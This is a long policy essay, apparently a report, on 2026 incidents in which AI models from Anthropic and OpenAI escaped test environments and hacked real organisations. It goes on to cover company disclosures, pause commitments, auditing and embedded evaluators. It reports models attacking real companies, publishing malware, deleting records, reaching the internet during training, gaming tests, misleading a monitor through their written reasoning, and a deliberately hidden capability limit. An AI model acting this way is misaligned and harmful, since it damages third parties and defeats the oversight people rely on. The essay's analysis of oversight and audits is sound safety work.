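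Hugging Face noticed the breach of its systems before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and by then the agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

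That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. The third model, used only for internal research, broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

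Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting to look, but the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. The search also missed a case from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic discovered that case in August while gathering records for the evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

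CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their models during tests.

In another escape, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's restrictions and used a public chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

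| Event | When it happened | Who found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers use Mythos Preview | From 7 April | Not known; Bloomberg reported it | About two weeks later |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | 9 September, after more than seven months |
| Three other Claude models do the same | April or later | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July, after up to four months |
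| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet in training | 20 September | OpenAI, in 15 minutes | Within a week |

In most of these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI told the public within days of learning what their models had done. The long delays happened because the companies had not checked what their models were doing.

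Both companies had also protected their customers' use of the models better than their own tests. OpenAI ran its tests without the safeguards it gives the public. When it later added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to similar tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the three break-ins it disclosed in July. The companies left the safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them, but this means a developer's private use can be riskier than the public's use of the same model.

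Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, behaved worst. In a simulation based on an earlier incident involving the model, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. These results support the claim that the model is dangerous without safeguards, but they also count against the idea that it is safe as long as the developer has it.

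On 26 September Axios reported that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Such incidents may help explain the fears about unreleased models that employees described in November. The number may make the problem look worse than it is, because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for instance, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

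### How candid were the companies?

Anthropic's first account of its incidents was too lenient toward its models. In July it judged the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the break-ins partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Nine days later, Anthropic withdrew much of its July account. It had rerun the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident, the model usually continued its attack,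 so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Few companies correct themselves so thoroughly in public, and Anthropic also released the full Mythos 5 transcript so others could check its analysis. But for about a month, outsiders had only the earlier, milder account. The company had wanted to disclose quickly, which is a fair excuse for leaving things out but a weaker one for reassuring people.

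OpenAI's disclosures came in stages. In July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, as saying the company should share far more so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, including the warnings it had missed in May. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation the same day. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

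More cases came to light within days, some reported by outside researchers. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Sam Altman acknowledged that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked.

Some analysts suspected that even the admissions were advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased Anthropic's message as a boast that it had beaten OpenAI by three break-ins to one. The break-ins were a poor advertisement, even if they did show some skill. Claude had mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. The publicity also brought a political backlash. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced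 an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

Fable 5's hidden limit on help with building language models is harder to excuse, because Anthropic imposed it deliberately. The system card disclosed the practice, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the limit had caused it. An outsider testing the model's skill at AI research might have recorded the weakened performance as its real ability.

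Anthropic made the limit visible within days. It could have done so from the start, since an open refusal protects against misuse about as well as a hidden one, unless users respond by rewording their requests. The quick reversal counts in the company's favour, but it came after outsiders read the system card and objected.

### Promises about pausing

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic promised instead to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models.

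Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. That is a serious argument, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The company could then still hope, however, that competitors or governments would follow. The change also made the policy harder to enforce, because outsiders could have compared the old promise with the company's published standards, whereas the new one depends on two judgements that Anthropic makes about itself and its competitors. The weaker version was already in force when the company announced Mythos Preview in April.

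After the July discoveries, Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, although its policy no longer contained the old promise. Dropping the promise therefore didn't rule out pauses, but it left outsiders unable to predict them.

OpenAI's promises became stricter over the same period. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of ability needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

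This rule takes effect too late. The extra protection starts once the company has classified a model as Critical, but the company needs dangerous tests to classify it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such a test. OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposed that developers be required to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run of the type that had gone wrong. It called fully rigorous safety cases an aspiration. OpenAI can still rewrite its rules whenever it likes, as Anthropic did.

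### What the developers gave up and tightened

Both companies lost time and used extra computing power because they were cautious. Besides its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run of the same type on hold in August. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. In September, OpenAI also gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

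Anthropic had begun earlier. In February it threw away three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to game its tests. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and for about a month it froze changes to its training tasks while it checked them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings. The company also admitted that this effort had overlooked its tests, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the break-ins happened.

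OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and use by customers. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main changes. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A research model's output must stop within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

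This would be a big improvement on the two and a half hours in September. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order, so the faster shutdown helps only if monitoring detects the problem and the order is sent. The September run also had an automatic shutdown, and OpenAI had based its safety case for that run on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. The new system deserves more confidence than the old one, but most of that added confidence should wait until it has stopped a real escape.

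### Would anyone else have done better?

These failures show that developers are not perfectly safe keepers, but they don't refute the premise that only the developer should be trusted. Someone who holds that premise can accept every failure and reply that others would have done worse. Testing that reply requires knowing how governments, partners and auditors have done with the same models.

The evidence on governments is thin. On 4 August AISI, Britain's testing institute, reported that Mythos 5 had taken several unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose but misjudged the risk. The incident shows that an expert public body can also lose control of a model.

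AISI's incident does not show that AISI is worse at this than Anthropic. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 test runs it had searched, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate would be more than twice as high if its incident was one run in 10,000, but less than a quarter of Anthropic's if it was one in 100,000. A fair comparison would also have to account for how dangerous the tests were and how thoroughly each organisation had searched its records.

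Partners have a mixed record. Unauthorised people gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor, and all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic shares the blame because it chose these firms and had not checked their security well enough. It had been sharing Mythos 5 since June, but at the end of August it was still writing safety practices for the organisations that use the model without its cyber safeguards. Very little is public about how well those organisations have guarded their access.

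A developer could reasonably argue that each additional organisation with access to a model adds risk, even if all of them are careful. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an unauthorised person in, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. This is an argument against sharing a model widely, as Anthropic does in Project Glasswing, but it has little force against adding a single public body to check the developer's decisions.

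In two cases, outsiders caught something that the model's developer had missed. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems, and disclosed it three days before OpenAI's alarm. The public software library where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package automatically removed the package after about an hour, months before Anthropic knew about it. Many outsiders would do worse, as the organisations that noticed nothing show.

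Auditors can do much of their work without keeping a model. METR and Redwood needed records and access to staff to investigate OpenAI's incident, and neither is as dangerous to lose as a set of weights. The company that built a model may well be the best place to store it, but somebody else is better placed to decide whether the company is storing it safely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for stronger public institutions that test models before release and support independent assessments.

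The record also makes candid companies look worse than silent ones, because outsiders hear about an incident only if somebody finds and reports it. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents in a year. One finds 15 and publishes them all, while the other finds four and publishes two. The first looks more than seven times as dangerous, but it is the better keeper because it can fix 15 problems and the other can fix only four. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deserve some credit for the length of their lists. A developer with no reported incidents should get no credit until it shows that it has searched for them. One search may not be enough. Anthropic's first search missed the oldest of its four break-ins, which the company found only while preparing records for an outside investigator.

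## Independent audit and evaluators inside the company

Premise 4 of the argument for withholding is that having an outside body check the developer or share the decision could not work as well as letting the developer decide alone. The claim about checking is easier to test because outsiders have started checking developers. In an independent audit, an outside body examines a developer's models and claims against a stated standard. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic took in embedded evaluators in 2026, but nobody has published an audit of its decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

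### What an auditor would examine

An audit of that decision would begin with the danger tests. The auditor could repeat the Firefox experiment, count the flaw reports that contractors rejected, and run the missing comparison with public models on an equal budget. The auditor would need only the models, the test records and some computing power.

How long it makes sense to withhold a model depends on the state of its safeguards. With dated test results, an auditor could tell whether Fable 5's filters passed their last tests in the week before the launch, or whether Anthropic was too pessimistic when it said on 2 June that no adequate safeguards existed.

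Whether a developer can be trusted to keep a model safely depends partly on its security and on how its own staff use the model. An auditor would check who can log in, including through vendors, and might have spotted the unauthorized users who had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. The auditor would also ask what Anthropic's staff did with the model from 24 February, how much of that work the company monitored, and how much of it went into building the next model.

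The developer's choice of partners also leaves records. An auditor would want to see the selection criteria, the names of organisations that met them but were not chosen, and staff messages about the list. Staff messages about the announcement would also help to settle whether it was a sales pitch, as cynics claim.

### What each kind of access can expose

An auditor can catch only the false statements that its access lets it test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, noted that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. With this, the weakest kind, the auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) and the ability to retrain the model. Grey-box access gives some of this,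 such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company made and uses the model, such as documents, code, training data and internal test results, and can extend to staff interviews and incident logs.

| What the auditor gets | A false statement it could expose | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The safeguards block requests for exploits | Rare failures, hidden abilities, and the company's conduct |
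| Model internals and retraining | The model lacks an ability, when it has only learned to refuse | How staff use the model, and which tests the company left out |
| Documents and test records | Reviewers confirmed nearly all the flaws, when the company counted only the best candidates | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Staff and incident logs | The company monitors all internal use and has had no escapes | Incidents nobody logged, and careful concealment |

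Querying a model is better for checking a claim that it is dangerous than a claim that it is safe, because a model may still be able to do harm however many harmless answers it gives. A single working exploit is enough to prove that a model can write exploits, which is why the AI Security Institute could confirm part of Anthropic's claim just by using the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, partly because the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the auditor has the same system as everyone else. Some early testers had a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the partners did. Fable 5's hidden limit on help with building language models would have misled an auditor measuring that skill. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test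 questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor can miss rare failures even when the developer is honest. Claude models broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. An auditor who made 1,000 similar runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one break-in, and would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. Someone with the logs could have found all six without running the model.

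Auditors most need access to a model's internals when a company says its model can't do something. Anthropic expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if everyone had Mythos Preview. An auditor could test part of that claim by retraining a copy of the model to stop refusing and then measuring what it can do. Casper and colleagues describe a way to do such work in which the auditor can run any process on the developer's computers but can't copy the model's weights off them.

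Internal documents can show that a true statement is misleading. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. Nobody could have noticed by querying Claude that this was misleading, but the evaluator METR also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

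An auditor with access to staff and working systems can test claims about monitoring. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. In March, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new vulnerabilities.

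Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to sell or supply embedded evaluation, but the dates support its argument, since an OpenAI team had noticed warning signs more than a month before the break-in. An evaluator with access to that team's reports could have raised the alarm, though OpenAI's managers underestimated the problem and might not have listened.

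### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed current auditing scheme comes from Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, and his institute AVERI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep, secure access to non-public information verify leading developers' safety and security claims. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo, which do this kind of evaluation.

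The auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security, internal deployment and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. The audit would therefore cover a decision to withhold a model.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of AI Assurance Levels from 1 to 4. Level 1 was the best practice when they wrote in January. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader review of the organisation. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and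 4 are not yet feasible for technical and organisational reasons.

So an auditor today may catch a company in a false statement but cannot certify that it has made none. That limit, which a supporter of premise 4 could cite, is a poor reason to rely on the developer alone, because a company's unsupported word gives less assurance than even a level 1 audit.

The proposal also calls for audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and for new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Under such a rule, the company could not have relied indefinitely on an April finding that general access to Mythos Preview was too dangerous. That finding would have had to be reviewed once the new safeguards were ready, and again when a competitor released a similar model.

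### The evaluators at Anthropic

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The first partner Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

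A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit, was getting employee-like access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR team members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. For a 2025 review, by comparison, Anthropic had given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

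News reports differed on how freely METR can publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that it can require redactions. Both are right, and METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research illustrates the difference.

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on that assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had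 kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A British parliamentary committee then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

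The arrangement therefore replaces trust in Anthropic with trust in METR. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, because METR does not sell Claude. But MPs who doubt METR's judgement have no way to check it, and the reason for the redactions again serves both public safety and Anthropic's business. A committee of MPs is also unlikely to help a rival AI company, so Anthropic could have offered to show its members the evidence in private, under conditions it considered secure.

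### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk assessments despite its access to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that was weak evidence given its sample size, questions and framing. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A decision to withhold a model needs this kind of second opinion on whether the model has crossed a threshold.

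Still, Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

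Gyges is right about the company's power to dismiss its evaluators. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since a company trying to do that would be unlikely to choose METR, which had criticised its last risk report. METR might still have been harsher if it had not needed the company to invite it back.

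From mid-February to mid-March, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This period included the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

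The companies could not block the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any of them could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR also challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

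METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the research assessment. Anthropic's stated criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator can depend on access as much as on money, because without access it has nothing to evaluate. Accenture, by contrast, helps companies and governments adopt AI, so a report that scared customers away from the leading models could hurt its main business.

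### What happened when Gujarat's plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to submit yearly reports from outside environmental auditors, and the plants used to choose and pay these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept the usual system.

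For the other half, the experiment assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over a limit. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the cuts came mostly from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend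 on finding more honest auditors.

Under the usual system, passing a particulate audit was weak evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of 100 plants, 41 were within the limit, but auditors passed 93. Even if all seven failures were correct, a pass raised the chance that a plant was within the limit only from 41% to 44%. If the new system removed 80% of the passes given to plants over the limit, a pass would raise that chance to about 80%.

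The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the threat of a repeat measurement. Its plainest lesson still applies to AI. Auditors have a reason to please clients who choose and pay them, and changing that can make a big difference within two years.

Other parts of the lesson apply less well to AI. Smokestack emissions have a legal limit and can be measured against it, but nobody has set a limit on how good at hacking a model may be. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, and if three or four qualified evaluators were assigned to them at random, each would soon be back at a company it already knew. Gujarat's auditors also mostly knew the truth and misreported it, while an AI evaluator may not know how dangerous a model is.

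Central payment and repeat checks would be easier to copy. Every large developer could pay into a fund, from which a public body would hire evaluators, set their terms and decide when to replace them. The public body could also have a second team rerun a random tenth of the first team's tests. Even if there were only two competent evaluators in the world, each would know that the other might check its work.

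### What the Accord and Amodei's law would change

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September, lets the companies choose their auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* added, however, that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

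The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a government task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

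Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with one. The company will also write the minimum standards for its own audit, which are due a month later. Nothing in the list requires an auditor to ask why a company withheld a model or how it picked its partners.

Professional auditors have complained too. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an article for Fortune, Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from being undercut by careless ones. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits and might gain from rules that favour established firms. But a price war is a real danger when companies are only required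 to have an auditor, because the cheapest will often look least closely.

To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American body that polices company accountants. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot choose a lenient one, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

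Legislation could make the evaluators harder to remove. At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development, such as his waiting period. If a law required embedded evaluators, Anthropic could no longer end the practice on its own. But if the law let the company choose its evaluators, it could still replace one that had annoyed it, which would leave it in much the same position as the plants in Gujarat before the experiment.

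Amodei would let states pass stricter rules and would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. The second matters for audits because a company that could use a clean report as a defence in court would have one more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

### Scarce people, leaks and immature tests

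Few people can do this work. *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so money is not the only constraint. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

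METR's assessment of a single question took about 27 person-weeks. If the danger tests, safeguards, security, internal use and choice of partners each took as long to assess, six evaluators would need about 23 weeks to audit a decision to withhold a model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. A full audit started from scratch in April would have finished too late to affect the most important choices, though a narrow one that only repeated the main danger tests might have finished in time. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they already know the systems and the staff when a decision comes up.

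Developers also worry that every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. In March, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). It also limits what its own staff know. At the strictest of its six confidentiality levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

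Evaluators who work on the developer's own equipment never need to take the weights away, which further reduces the risk of a leak. That risk justifies keeping the number of evaluators small and their security strict, but it is a weak reason to have no evaluators, particularly for a company that had already given about 50 organisations use of the model.

The objection that tests are immature is more serious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor who vouches for a model's good character may therefore only add another opinion. As her title suggests, one remedy is to publish the evidence so that many people can argue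 about it.

This objection applies much more strongly to a model that is dangerous because it deceives people, like GPT-6.1 Astra, than to one that is dangerous because it can attack software. Auditors can test directly whether an exploit takes over a machine. Much of an audit also concerns facts about the company, such as how many reports the contractors rejected, whether Anthropic applied its criteria evenly, and when its filters passed their tests. Auditors can establish these facts now, while methods for measuring a model's intentions are still being developed.

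### Approval as publicity

An auditor can also help a company sell its models. If outside experts confirmed that a model was too dangerous for the public, the announcement would attract even more attention, and customers with access to the model might value it more. A favourable report on the company's security would be just as useful for sales. The company would gain most if the public knew that an audit had taken place but not what the auditors had examined.

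Brundage and colleagues would require a standard report that states the audit's scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions. That would make it harder for a company to present an audit of its danger tests as approval of its whole decision to withhold a model. A company could also commit, before the audit, to publishing the auditor's conclusions whatever they are. If it can see them before deciding whether to publish, the public will hear mostly about the audits that went well, so a good result will mean little.

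Even a critical report leaves the decision with the developer. When METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, it could publish that view, but only Anthropic could act on it. Similarly, an auditor, or any hospital or software maker that the company had left out, could object to the choice of Glasswing partners but could not change it.

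## Sharing access under rules the developer does not set

Premise 4 also implies that no outside body could usefully help choose who gets a model. Anthropic no longer acts as if that were true. Since October, it has reviewed every application for its least restricted cyber access with the US government. This leaves open who else should have a say and who should write the rules.

### How people get access now

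The government already had an informal say in the spring. At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, for a total of about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the opposition to concerns about security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new members with the government. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had opposed. The announcement mentioned several weeks of work with the government but did not explain what had changed.

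The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

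Since then, Anthropic has opened its strongest models to applicants it did not invite. Under the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access also covers writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply for it, and each can have up to 75 users. Specialized Access, with up to 25 users, is for teams that test systems like power grids and interbank transfers. All three tiers include the current Mythos model.

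Approval matters because Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. In an example published by OpenAI, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a known flaw in React, a widely used web toolkit, and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool to check which version a site was running. For an approved user, the same model built a vulnerable server and working attack code for a demonstration.

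An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details and vouch for their own security. Those applying for Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their testing work, such as a professional accreditation. Anthropic keeps approved users' data by default to check for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

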